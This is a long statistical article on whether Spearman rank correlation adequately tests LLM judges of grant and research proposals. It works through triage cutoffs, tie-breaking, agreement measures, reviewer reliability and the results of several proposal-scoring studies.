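# Spearman rank correlation as a test of LLM judges of research and funding proposals, and what it misses in triage decisions

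## Model graders and the decisions they are asked to make

Funders, journals and conferences ask experts to judge which research deserves money or publication. In the last few years, some have begun to try large language models for part of that work. A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a large language model prompted to read a submission (a grant proposal, paper or project report) and score it. To test one, researchers usually have it score submissions that experts have already scored, then report how well the two rankings match. The usual measure is Spearman's rho, a correlation between two sets of ranks that runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

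A funder, though, uses scores at particular points in a review and rarely needs the whole ranking at once. A mistake does far more harm at some of those points than at others.

### From submission to cutoff

Grant review follows much the same steps in most countries. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's funding of academic research, has published a generic outline. Administrative staff check that the application is eligible, two or three outside experts review it remotely, a panel ranks all the applications, and the funder's leadership approves the result.

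In practice, proposals are sorted in several stages. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,267 proposals from four 2023 UKRI calls and describes how they were assessed. Individual reviewers were each asked to read one proposal and gave it a whole-number score from 1 to 6. Proposals with low average scores went no further. Panel members each read several of the remaining proposals, along with the reviewers' scores and comments, and gave each a "prescore" from 0 to 10. Some panels could use the prescores to drop more proposals without discussing them. The panel then met, agreed a final score for each remaining proposal and ranked them, without knowing how many would be funded.

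According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, once proposals are ranked, the funder either funds them from the top of the list until the budget runs out or sorts them into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier are funded first, those in the middle tier compete for the remaining money, and those in the bottom tier get none. The funder may choose among the middle-tier proposals partly at random.

A cutoff is the score or rank at which the decision about a submission changes. A single review can have several cutoffs, such as one for the shortlist, perhaps one after the prescores, and one where the budget ends. Triage is an early sort that decides which submissions get full expert review. Funders used triage long before anyone proposed using a model for it. In an interdisciplinary UKRI scheme, three members of a college of reviewers score each short outline, the chairs look again at outlines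 with divergent scores, and at most 300 go on to the full stage (UKRI, 2023).

Here, a fundable submission is one that full expert review would have selected. This definition leaves open whether the experts choose well, but the alternatives are worse. Thelwall and colleagues point out that judging proposals by their results would punish reasonable ideas that failed through bad luck, such as a vaccine that researchers had to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Results also exist only for proposals that received funding. The definition makes fundability depend on the budget. If the budget covers the top 80 proposals one year and the top 60 the next, an unchanged proposal ranked 70th is fundable only in the first year.

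### How a model grader arrives at a score

The procedure is simple enough to describe in full. Thelwall and colleagues first told the model that it was an expert academic reviewer and gave it the funder's own criteria, such as the vision of the project, the approach, and the team's ability to deliver. One version of this instruction spelled the criteria out at length and another merely listed them. Next came the six-point scale with a description of each point, from 6 for an outstanding application that meets every criterion to an exceptional level, down to 1 for a flawed one. The model had to write an assessment and then give a score, with fractions if necessary. The text of the proposal came last. (It was only part of the proposal: the researchers had the vision and approach sections and nothing else, so the model was scoring the team's abilities largely blind.)

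Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, asked a model to assess Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. It had to give three scores from 0 to 4, for the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence. The prompt mentioned the year several times so that the model would not mark thirty-year-old ideas down as out of date.

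Both teams ran the model repeatedly on each proposal and averaged the scores. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same proposal can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Averaging reduces this random variation and makes the scale finer, which matters when a single run would leave many proposals tied. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 4 four times and 5 once, where the mean of 4.2 suggests that the proposal may be slightly better than a 4. They also varied the wording of the request slightly, because earlier work had found that this helped. They used five wordings, each with the long and the short instruction, for a total of ten runs per proposal. Sandström and Thelwall used five runs.

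Averaging a model's scores over several runs can only reduce errors that differ between runs. If the model overrates fluent prose every time, averaging ten runs will not reduce that bias.

Averaging also doesn't bring the scores into line with the human scale. In one engineering and physical sciences call of 524 proposals, the experts' review scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82. Scores averaged over ten runs of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model that anyone can download, had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The model rated nearly every proposal very good or excellent. Both teams therefore ignored the scores' values and used only their order.

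### Four jobs for a grader

The most discussed use of a model grader is to reject weak submissions early. The grader scores everything, and the submissions at the bottom never reach full review. For this decision, all that matters about the ranking is whether fundable submissions fall below the cutoff. Shuffling the top half of the list at random would do no harm. A weak submission that survives triage takes up only some hours of reviewing that the funder would have spent anyway, but when triage removes a fundable submission, a wrong rejection, the applicant loses a grant and the funder loses a project it would have chosen. Because the submission never gets its full review, nobody discovers the error unless someone goes back through the rejected pile. The natural measure of success is recall, the share of fundable submissions that survive triage. The Spanish foundation la Caixa already runs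 a scheme of this kind, in which human reviewers must agree before a submission is dropped.

The requirements are different when a grader replaces one reviewer. Its score is averaged with human scores, so its ranking has to be about right along its whole length, and here the size of the scores matters too. Suppose two reviewers give proposal A a 5 each and proposal B a 4 each. A third human reviewer who gave A a 3 and B a 6 would put B ahead, by 4.67 to 4.33. Suppose instead that the third score comes from the grader in the engineering call, and that it disagrees with the two reviewers by a typical amount for it, scoring A one standard deviation below its mean (4.4) and B one above (5.0). A still wins, by 4.8 to 4.33. Unless the funder rescales the grader's scores, replacing the third reviewer is close to having only two. Any single error does limited damage, because the other reviewers'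 scores dilute it and a panel follows. But the grader's quirks would affect every proposal in the call, while a human reviewer's affect only a handful.

A tie-break is a choice between submissions whose expert scores are equal or too close to separate. If the experts cannot tell two submissions apart, the funder loses almost nothing by its own standard when the wrong one wins. The grader only has to do better than a coin toss, or as well as another round of panel discussion in less time. Sandström and Thelwall think it possible that letting the model decide would be "at least as fair, and quicker". For the applicants, a whole grant is still at stake. The part of the ranking that has to be right is a narrow band around the cutoff, made up of submissions that experts scored alike. A grader may do fairly well over the full range because it can separate strong proposals from hopeless ones, yet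 be no help within that band.

The last job is to flag unusual human scores. Sandström and Thelwall have in mind "unlucky" applications that happened to draw several harsh reviewers, and "lucky" ones that drew generous reviewers. The grader raises a flag when it places an individual submission far from where the experts did, so a grader that reproduced their scores perfectly would never raise one. To be useful, it has to judge correctly the submissions that the experts misjudged, and a correlation with their scores cannot show that it does. Errors do little harm as long as a flag leads only to a second reading. A false alarm takes up a reader's time, and a missed case leaves the applicant no worse off than before.

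### Why funders are interested

The plainest reason is the growing number of applications. In September 2026 the European Union's scheme for postdoctoral fellowships closed with 21,627 applications for about 1,600 places, 26.7% more applications than the year before, according to Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026). The European Research Council's Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 proposals in October, 60% more than a year earlier. The council plans to award 373 grants, down from 421, as Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reported. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon collected figures from 12 funders in six countries, and RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that these funders received 57% more applications in 2025 than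 in 2022, with growth in individual schemes between 14% and 142%.

Rees and Wilsdon think that generative AI accounts for a good part of this, because it makes a presentable proposal so much quicker to write. They expect funders to face piles of polished applications among which any choice is largely arbitrary, and they want funders to use AI themselves for shortlisting. The timing fits their explanation, but other things changed as well. The European Research Council now accepts applicants up to ten years after the doctorate, where the limit used to be seven, and that alone brought thousands more researchers into the pool. (It cannot explain the council's Advanced Grants, for established researchers, where The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports a 37% rise between 2024 and 2026.)

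In Britain, tight funding contributes at least as much to the squeeze. UKRI's *Statistical Publication* counts 24,172 applications in the financial year 2025–26, 35% more than in 2019–20. But the number UKRI assessed fell by about a third between 2023–24 and 2025–26, to 19,082. Awards fell by 53%, so the share of applications that won funding dropped from 27% to 19%. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) also attributes part of the pressure to tighter finances.

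Reviewers are scarce too. Sandström and Thelwall cite a personal communication that reviewers decline nine in ten of UKRI's requests. Finding willing reviewers takes time, and in its July 2026 strategy, UKRI promises to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031. For applicant-led funding, where researchers choose their own topics, the median was 195 days in 2025–26 and the target is 90, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. Wonkhe's *UKRI’s new strategy* gives a target of 60 days for calls on topics set by the funder.

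In October 2026, UKRI began introducing eight measures, including limits on applications where it expects very high demand, more use of distributed peer review (applicants to a call review one another's proposals), and a test of triage in which its own staff may reject applications at the outset. UKRI is introducing AI more cautiously. It will start with a retrospective trial that compares what a model would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made, and it says that human judgement will stay central. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, has agreed to redo its review of a cybersecurity call after an outcry over an AI triage that rejected half the proposals.

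### From a positive correlation to a role in decisions

Published evidence on model graders for grant proposals consists mostly of rank correlations. Sandström and Thelwall found a weak positive correlation with the experts' scores and concluded that models "may have role in application triage or tie-breaking". Thelwall and colleagues found correlations of similar size for the British proposals. They judged these too weak for the final panel stage but thought that a model might help to find the weakest proposals for quick rejection. Both groups reason tentatively that because the model's ranking agrees with the experts' ranking better than chance would, the model may be useful at some stage of the review. Any funder with more submissions than reviewers could make the same argument, including funders of AI safety research.

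Rho summarizes agreement over the entire list, so very different graders can have the same value. In a long list without ties, a grader that identifies the worst tenth of submissions perfectly and orders the rest at random would have a rho of about 0.27, close to the average of 0.26 that Thelwall and colleagues report for their best model against the reviewers' mean scores. A grader that identifies the best tenth perfectly and orders the rest at random would have the same rho. If a funder with money for a fifth of the submissions rejected the bottom tenth of each grader's ranking, using the first grader would exclude no fundable submissions, but using the second would exclude about one in nine of the fundable submissions outside its top tenth.

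## What Spearman's coefficient measures and why studies rely on it

Rho is simple enough to calculate by hand, and the calculation shows why a disagreement counts the same wherever it falls in the list.

### Computing rho

This example uses six submissions, A to F. Each has an expert score, averaged over several reviewers on a six-point scale, and a model score, averaged over several runs. The numbers are invented, but the model's scores are high and close together, like those of Gemma 3 27B in the engineering call. For each submission, d is the difference between its expert rank and its model rank.

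| Submission | Expert score | Expert rank | Model score | Model rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 1 | 4.8 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 5.0 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 4.5 | 3 | 5.0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4.0 | 4 | 4.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 3.5 | 5 | 4.3 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 2.5 | 6 | 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the two columns of ranks. (Pearson's is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures how close the points on a scatter plot come to a straight line.) With R for the expert ranks and S for the model's ranks,

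rho = cov(R, S) / (SD(R) × SD(S))

where SD is the standard deviation and cov is the covariance, which is positive when high ranks in one column tend to go with high ranks in the other. If there are no ties, each column holds the whole numbers from 1 to n, only in a different order. The means and standard deviations are then the same for every list of that length. Only the differences between paired ranks can vary, and the formula simplifies to

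rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 26, so rho is 1 − (6 × 26)/(6 × 35), or 0.26. The best model in the British study averaged the same value, which indicates weak agreement. If the funder rejected the two submissions the model scored lowest, it would lose E, which the experts ranked fifth, and B, which they ranked second.

Reviewers who score in whole numbers produce many ties. By convention, tied submissions share the average of the places they would fill. Suppose the expert scores came from a single reviewer who gave A, B and C a 5, D and E a 4, and F a 3. A, B and C fill places 1 to 3, so each gets rank 2. D and E fill places 4 and 5, so each gets rank 4.5, and F stays at 6. The short formula assumes no repeated ranks, so it gives 0.33 here instead of the correct value of 0.28, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Ties can also lower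 the highest rho a grader can reach. A grader that gave six different scores, and never ranked a submission above one this reviewer scored higher, would have a rho of 0.93.

### What the ranks leave out

Ranking discards the mean and spread of the scores, and anything else that an order-preserving change of scale would alter. Rho would still be 0.26 if every model score in the table were raised by a point, halved or squared. It would also be 0.26 if the experts had given F a 1.0 instead of a 2.5.

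Because Spearman's coefficient (rho) compares only ranks, one extreme score cannot dominate the result, and researchers can compare a harsh grader with a lenient one. But it also hides some large faults. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' marks with human marks on the same physics work. In one test, the models marked 1,151 answers to school and university questions against a false solution. They followed it and their marks moved away from the human marks, but the rank order held up, so rho alone would not have revealed that the answer key was wrong.

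Converting scores to ranks also removes differences in spread. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model and a human rater scored 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and a refined version of that output. Their scores ranked the code similarly, with a rho of 0.77, but the model scored the refined versions higher by a margin 2.8 times as large as the human rater's. Because there was only one human rater, we can't tell which margin was more accurate.

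### Kendall's tau-b and the random pair

A rho of 0.26 has no simple meaning as a percentage. Kendall's tau-b, which comes from counting pairs of submissions, nearly does. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, write the formula in terms of four counts:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₑ)(C + D + Tₘ))

C is the number of pairs that the experts and the model put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tₑ is the number of pairs tied only on the expert score, and Tₘ is the number tied only on the model score.

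The six submissions in the table make 15 pairs, with no ties. The model orders nine pairs as the experts do and six the opposite way, so tau-b is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2. When there are no ties, (1 + tau)/2 is the chance that the model puts a randomly chosen pair in the experts' order. Here that chance is 0.6, or nine out of 15.

Thelwall and colleagues calculated tau-b for this purpose. For their best model it lay between 0.15 and 0.22, which they translate into picking the better of two proposals 57% to 61% of the time, if the experts' mean scores are right. A coin would manage 50%. They call this a modest improvement on guessing, though perhaps comparable to what a panel discussion achieves. (Tau usually lies closer to zero than rho on the same data, at about two-thirds of its value when the correlation is weak. A tau of 0.2 in one study is therefore no worse than a rho of 0.26 or 0.3 in another.)

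When there are ties, converting tau-b to a share of correctly ordered pairs is only approximate. For the reviewer who scored in whole numbers, four of the 15 pairs are tied. The model orders seven of the other 11 correctly, or 64%. If each tied pair gets half credit, the expected score from a coin toss, the model's share over all 15 is 60%. Tau-b is 0.23, which converts to 62%, different from both figures. The discrepancy is smaller when there are fewer ties. If a tenth of the pairs in a call were tied on the expert score alone, a tau-b of 0.22 would mean that the model ordered 61.6% of the untied pairs correctly instead of 61%.

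Deutsch and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that tau-b gives a grader no credit for recognizing a tie. In their example, human raters give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic grader reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two scores, while another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first gets one pair wrong out of 15 and the second gets six wrong, since it separates every pair that the raters tied. Yet tau-b is 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second. They propose using the share of pairs that a grader orders correctly or correctly calls tied, which is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

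Their proposal suits translation, where a tie often means that professional translators found no errors in either text. In grant review, two submissions may tie only because a few whole-number scores happened to have the same average. A grader that separates them has not necessarily made a mistake, so tau-b's leniency does less harm in grant review than in translation.

A bigger limitation is that the 57% to 61% figure describes pairs drawn at random from the whole call, many of them far apart in quality, rather than the close pairs around a cutoff.

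### The case for using rho alone

Thelwall and colleagues used Spearman's rho as their only measure of performance. They argue that models are known to give higher scores than experts do, so measures of accuracy such as precision, recall and mean absolute deviation (the average size of the gap between two scores) are irrelevant. The models' scores are still useful for ranking, and can be converted to the human scale by subtracting one correction factor and multiplying by another. Funders also use final panel scores for ranking. Thelwall and colleagues therefore call rank correlation "the only useful measure of accuracy".

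Sandström and Thelwall had made much the same case for the Swedish applications. They add that funders essentially work down a ranking. Committees often adjust the order slightly, but the Swedish council did not change the reviewers' original scores.

Other researchers who test LLM judges also prefer correlations, but many add a second measure. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), in which a model and 16 managers rated answers to business problems, explains that indices of reliability between raters assume a shared scale. It still reports the percentage of cases in which the model came within one point of the human mean. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first tests correlation, then uses Cohen's kappa to check that a model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Kappa measures how often two raters choose the same category beyond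 what chance would produce. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median correlation with expert scores of 0.69 across 13 studies. It recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

The premise about high, bunched scores holds for the British proposals, where nearly every model had a higher mean than the reviewers and a smaller spread. In one funding call, though, the smallest model, with a billion parameters, spread its scores more widely than the reviewers did. The premise also does not hold everywhere. Yeadon and colleagues also had models mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Without examples to guide them, the models were harsher than the human markers, and their marks varied more.

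The same essays show why a study needs to test ranking. When the researchers showed the models examples of marked work, the models' average mark moved close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays was still barely correlated with the human ranking. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives those marks in reverse order has the right mean and spread, but a rho of −1. The researchers therefore treat rank order as essential and report it alongside measures of error.

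The argument is wrong to conclude from inaccurate scores that recall is irrelevant. Recall after a percentile cut does not depend on the scale of the scores, although mean absolute deviation does. If the fifth of submissions with the lowest model scores is removed, recall is the share of fundable submissions that remain. Adding a point to every model score, or compressing the scores into half the range, would leave the same submissions in the bottom fifth. Precision, here the share of rejected submissions that full review would also have rejected, would not change either. The scale matters only when the same numerical threshold is applied to both model and human scores. Thelwall and colleagues could have calculated recall from the ranks they already had. They lacked the final panel scores, but they could have treated the proposals with the highest mean reviewer scores as the fundable ones.

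Funders rely on the ranking alone only in the last step of the process, and even then they just need to know which submissions fall above the funding line. Earlier steps use the scores themselves. A UKRI panel member who saw a model's score of 4.4 among the reviewers' scores might think it respectable, even though it is low for that model.

### Why a cutoff does not transfer

The difference between ranks and scores matters most when a funder rejects everything below a fixed score. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate photographs, raters need only rank the faces consistently if the purpose is to pick out the highest and lowest. They have to agree on the scores themselves if the purpose is to select faces above or below a score set in advance.

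In the engineering call, the experts' scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while the model's had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Suppose both sets of scores followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which is roughly accurate enough for this purpose. Rejecting every proposal that scored below 4 would then remove about 33% of them by expert score (171 of 524), but about 1% by model score (four proposals). To reject a third of the proposals using the model's scores, the funder would have to set the cutoff at about 4.57.

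A funder that collects all submissions before deciding can rank them and reject the bottom third, whatever their scores. A fund that decides on applications as they arrive cannot do this, because it has not yet seen the later ones. It needs a cutoff score, which it can only set from earlier applications.

The two social science calls in the British data suggest how badly this could go. In one of them, the experts' mean was 4.27 and their standard deviation 0.81, against 4.61 and 0.35 for the model. About 37% of proposals would fall below 4 by expert score, and a cutoff of 4.49 on the model's scale would reject the same share. In the other call, the experts were slightly harsher, with a mean of 4.09, but the model was more generous, with a mean of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The cutoff of 4.49 would now reject about 7% of proposals, while the experts would put some 46% below 4.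 (UKRI supplied the proposals for this call as plain text and those for the other three as PDFs, which may have affected the model's scores. A fund that changed its application form could run into the same thing.)

The wording of the prompt also shifts the model's scores. In the engineering call, the model's mean score was 4.58 with the short instruction and 4.82 with the long one. Rejecting proposals that scored below 4.5 would remove about 41% of them with the short instruction and 13% with the long one. A fund that rewrote its prompt or moved to a newer model would have to reset its cutoff, even if rho stayed the same.

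Correction factors like those Thelwall and colleagues mention would also have to come from earlier applications, and they make a model's scores look like expert scores without making them as informative. For example, an engineering proposal that the model scored at 4.41, one standard deviation below its mean, would get a corrected score of 3.55 on the experts' scale. But if the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.26, the best estimate of the experts' score for such a proposal is about 4.16, only slightly below their average, because most of what lowered the model's score was unrelated to the experts' opinion. A fund that rejected the proposal because its corrected score was below 4 would be relying on weak evidence.

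### Measures of agreement

Some older statistics do detect when one rater scores higher overall than another. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from disagreement between raters or random error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) distinguishes absolute agreement, which requires raters' scores to be equal, from consistency, which allows them to differ by a constant amount. A grader that always scored half a point above the experts would have perfect consistency but not perfect absolute agreement.

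Sandström and Thelwall rejected an intraclass correlation because it relies on raters using the same range of the scale. The form they had in mind makes no allowance for one rater being systematically more generous. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, support rejecting that form when such a bias is present, calling it invalid and misleading. However, Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both the consistency and the absolute agreement forms in that case, since a gap between the two shows the bias.

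For the engineering call, an intraclass correlation on its own could not distinguish a grader that ranks proposals poorly from one that compresses the scale. If a model's scores were the experts' own scores, compressed to a standard deviation of 0.29 and shifted up to a mean of 4.70, its rho would be 1. Its intraclass correlation would be 0.63 for consistency and 0.55 for absolute agreement, because even the consistency form adjusts only for a constant shift and falls when the spreads differ. Sandström and Thelwall had good reason not to rely on the intraclass correlation alone, but they could have reported it alongside rho.

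Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed a simpler method. They subtract one measurement from the other for each subject, then report the mean difference plus and minus two standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of differences should fall between these "limits of agreement". In their example, 17 people blew into two kinds of meter that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, but the limits showed that the smaller meter could read 80 litres a minute below the larger one or 76 above it, a difference too large for clinical use.

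For the engineering call, again with a correlation of about 0.26, the limits would run from about 1.3 points below the expert score to 1.9 points above it, on a scale that spans only five points. The error also depends on the proposal's quality. A proposal the experts scored at 3 would typically get about 4.6 from the model, and one they scored at 5.5 would get about 4.8. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) show a milder case of the same pattern in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, using X-ray data that they altered for illustration. Two raters differ in one direction at low values and in the other at high values. A plot of the differences shows this clearly, even though the Spearman correlation is 0.94.

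## What the grant-proposal studies found, set against agreement among experts

Three studies provide most of the published evidence on how model graders rank real applications. The correlations between model and expert scores range from about 0.1 to 0.8, partly because experts often disagree with one another.

### Three tests on real applications

Sandström and Thelwall used fellowship applications from 1994 because Swedish law makes them public. They scanned 142 printouts, corrected the scanning errors by hand, and had Gemma 3 27B translate the Swedish ones into English. Six medium-sized models then scored the applications, once from the title and summary and once with the main text added. For the expert scores, the researchers averaged the panels' marks from 1994. The experts probably had information the models lacked, since the Swedish medical community was small and the panels seem to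 have considered the host laboratory.

The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average. The highest rho was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B when given only titles and summaries; with the full text, its rho was 0.24. The models' scores correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.34.

On the 26 applications that two panels had both scored, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62. The paper's abstract says the best model's correlation of 0.33 is "about half (56%)" of the human figure, but 0.33 divided by 0.62 is 53%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The paper's conclusion gives the 56% for a different result, the scores averaged over several models and both kinds of input. That would imply a rho of about 0.35, so the conclusion is probably right and the abstract probably gives the percentage for the wrong result.

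Neither percentage means much. With only 26 applications, the 95% confidence interval for agreement between panels runs from 0.32 to 0.81. Dividing 0.33 by each end gives 103% and 41%, so the model may have agreed with the experts as well as two panels agreed with each other, or less than half as well. This range leaves out the sampling error in the 0.33. The 26 applications were also unusual, because an application might go to a second panel if it seemed interdisciplinary.

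The British study is much larger, and it compares the model with individual experts. Thelwall and colleagues report these averages over the four calls for Gemma 3 27B, their best model:

| Correlation between | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the experts' mean score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Model and a single expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two experts | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model's agreement with expert scores was fairly close to a reviewer's but far below a panel member's. Some of the gap at the panel stage has little to do with the model's judgement. Panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which would tend to bring their prescores closer together. The model was given only two sections of the application and none of the reviewers' scores or comments. Prescores also exist only for shortlisted proposals, which affects the correlation.

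The highest correlations come from a much more specialized kind of application: two-page proposals to use the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, each scored by up to three experts. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) studied 20 rounds of proposals for three of the facility's instruments. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast commercial model from Google, compare every pair of proposals in a round and name the better one, rather than give scores. A round of 40 proposals makes 780 pairs, and each comparison costs about half a cent.

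They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for tournaments. It gives each proposal a strength, s, and assumes that proposal A beats proposal B with probability s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). An algorithm then finds the strengths that best fit the results. Rho with the experts' ranking varied between rounds from 0.2 to 0.8, and was typically about 0.6. (The abstract also says that it improves to at least 0.5, but only after the researchers removed the tenth of proposals on which model and experts differed most.)

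The way Ding and colleagues broke ties inflates these figures. They ranked proposals that experts had scored equally in the model's order, and settled ties in the model's ranking by the experts' scores. If the experts' scores divided 40 proposals into five tied groups of eight, this rule would give a model that ranked the proposals at random an average rho of about 0.18 instead of zero. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so the size of the effect is unknown, though ties on that scale could not produce a rho of 0.6. The neutron study also differs from the other two in its model, its method of comparison and the length of its proposals, and any of these might have helped.

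### Newer models

The Swedish and British studies both used open-weight models, which a funder can download and run on its own computers without sending confidential proposals elsewhere. UKRI made this a condition of access. Both teams also kept to medium-sized models because the largest need expensive equipment. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier work in which medium-sized models assessed academic writing nearly as well as larger ones.

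Most tests of newer models use research ideas or short plans that no funder assessed. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 machine-generated ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, such as novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts, averaged over the six qualities, was 0.59. The average for Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the size of the models in the British study, was 0.43. Stronger models agreed better with the experts, so size may matter more than the earlier work suggested.

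Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, had models score 70 one-page proposals by student teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores correlated with the mean human scores at a rho of 0.46, and GPT-4.1's at 0.42. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of model judges rated the novelty of 98 proposals in language processing, and its ratings correlated with expert ratings at a rho of 0.39.

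These correlations are well above the British 0.26, but the material may have been easier to rank. The experts' scores in *InsightPro* correlated with one another at 0.57, more than twice as strongly as those of UKRI's reviewers. The ideas came from six systems and may have varied more in quality than proposals competing for a grant. Strong models can also differ systematically from experts. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 both scored AI-written research plans about a point higher, out of five, than plans by physicists, while human reviewers rated both sets of plans alike.

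### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is how closely another, equally qualified set of reviewers would reproduce a score. A proposal's ideal score is the mean of the scores it would get from an unlimited number of such reviewers. A real reviewer's score is the ideal score plus a deviation, which might come from harshness, taste, haste or ignorance of the field. If different reviewers' deviations are unrelated, the correlation between two reviewers' scores equals the share of the variance in a single reviewer's scores that comes from differences in the ideal scores. For the British calls that share is 0.24, so about three-quarters of the variance depends on who reviewed the proposals.

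That is low but typical. Sandström and Thelwall cite correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers for American and European funders, and Thelwall and colleagues cite 0.2 for some 4,000 British social science proposals.

Averaging several reviewers cancels some of the deviations. If single reviewers correlate at r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k of them:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

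For three British reviewers this is 3(0.24)/(1 + 2(0.24)), or 0.49. For six, the most that a proposal normally had, it is 0.65.

Noise in the experts' mean scores limits how well any grader can correlate with them. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = correlation with the ideal scores × √reliability

A perfect grader, one that always gave the ideal score, would have a correlation of 1 with the ideal scores but only √0.49, or 0.70, with the mean of three reviewers. (The full formula also corrects for random variation in the grader's own scores. It is better left in here, because a funder would have to use the scores with that variation in them.)

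Low agreement between reviewers limits the agreement that any other system can be expected to reach, as Sandström and Thelwall write, but the limit is higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other. When two reviewers correlate at 0.24, a perfect grader would correlate at 0.49 with either of them and at 0.70 with the mean of three reviewers. The British model's correlation of 0.26 is far below that limit.

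Dividing by the ceiling estimates how the model would correlate with the ideal scores. For the British calls together this gives 0.38, against 0.49 for a single human reviewer. It can also be done call by call, using the model's correlations with single reviewers:

| Call | Two reviewers | Model and one reviewer | Model and ideal score (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
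| Engineering 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Social science 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Social science 2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The model agreed better with the engineering reviewers than with the social scientists. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the engineers agreed more with each other, and the last column supports this. Once disagreement among the experts is taken into account, the model did about equally well in all four calls.

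These formulas are for Pearson correlations and assume that reviewers are interchangeable and that their deviations are independent. The results are approximate for ranks and for scores on a six-point scale.

### Comparing a model with a reviewer

Thelwall and colleagues point out that the model's correlation with the reviewers' mean scores, 0.26, is higher than the correlation between two reviewers, 0.24. They add that against single reviewers the model does worse than another reviewer would, at 0.19. Setting 0.26 beside 0.24 flatters the model, because a mean of several scores is an easier target than one score. The size of the advantage follows from the same assumptions as before. If a grader correlates at c with single reviewers, its correlation with the mean of k reviewers is

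c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With c = 0.19, r = 0.24 and k = 3, the result is 0.26 (using the unrounded figures), almost exactly what the study found. Averaging across the reviewers is therefore enough to raise the correlation from 0.19 to 0.26.

A fair comparison measures the model and a human reviewer against the same target, which must exclude that reviewer's own score. Against the mean of two British reviewers' scores, the formula gives about 0.24 for the model and 0.31 for a third reviewer. By this measure, the model agrees with reviewers roughly three-quarters as well as another reviewer does.

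*Style over Substance?* (2026) used this design on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. For each paper, the researchers held out one human reviewer and compared both that reviewer and the model with the mean of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer than the human did, with 0.88 against 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical scores. But this scale measures distance from the mean, so it favors graders who avoid extreme scores. If reviewers agreed only as well as UKRI's do, a grader that gave every submission the overall average would land about a quarter closer to the mean of two reviewers than a third reviewer would, without distinguishing better submissions from worse ones. Sonnet's scores did distinguish them to some extent, ranking an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time.

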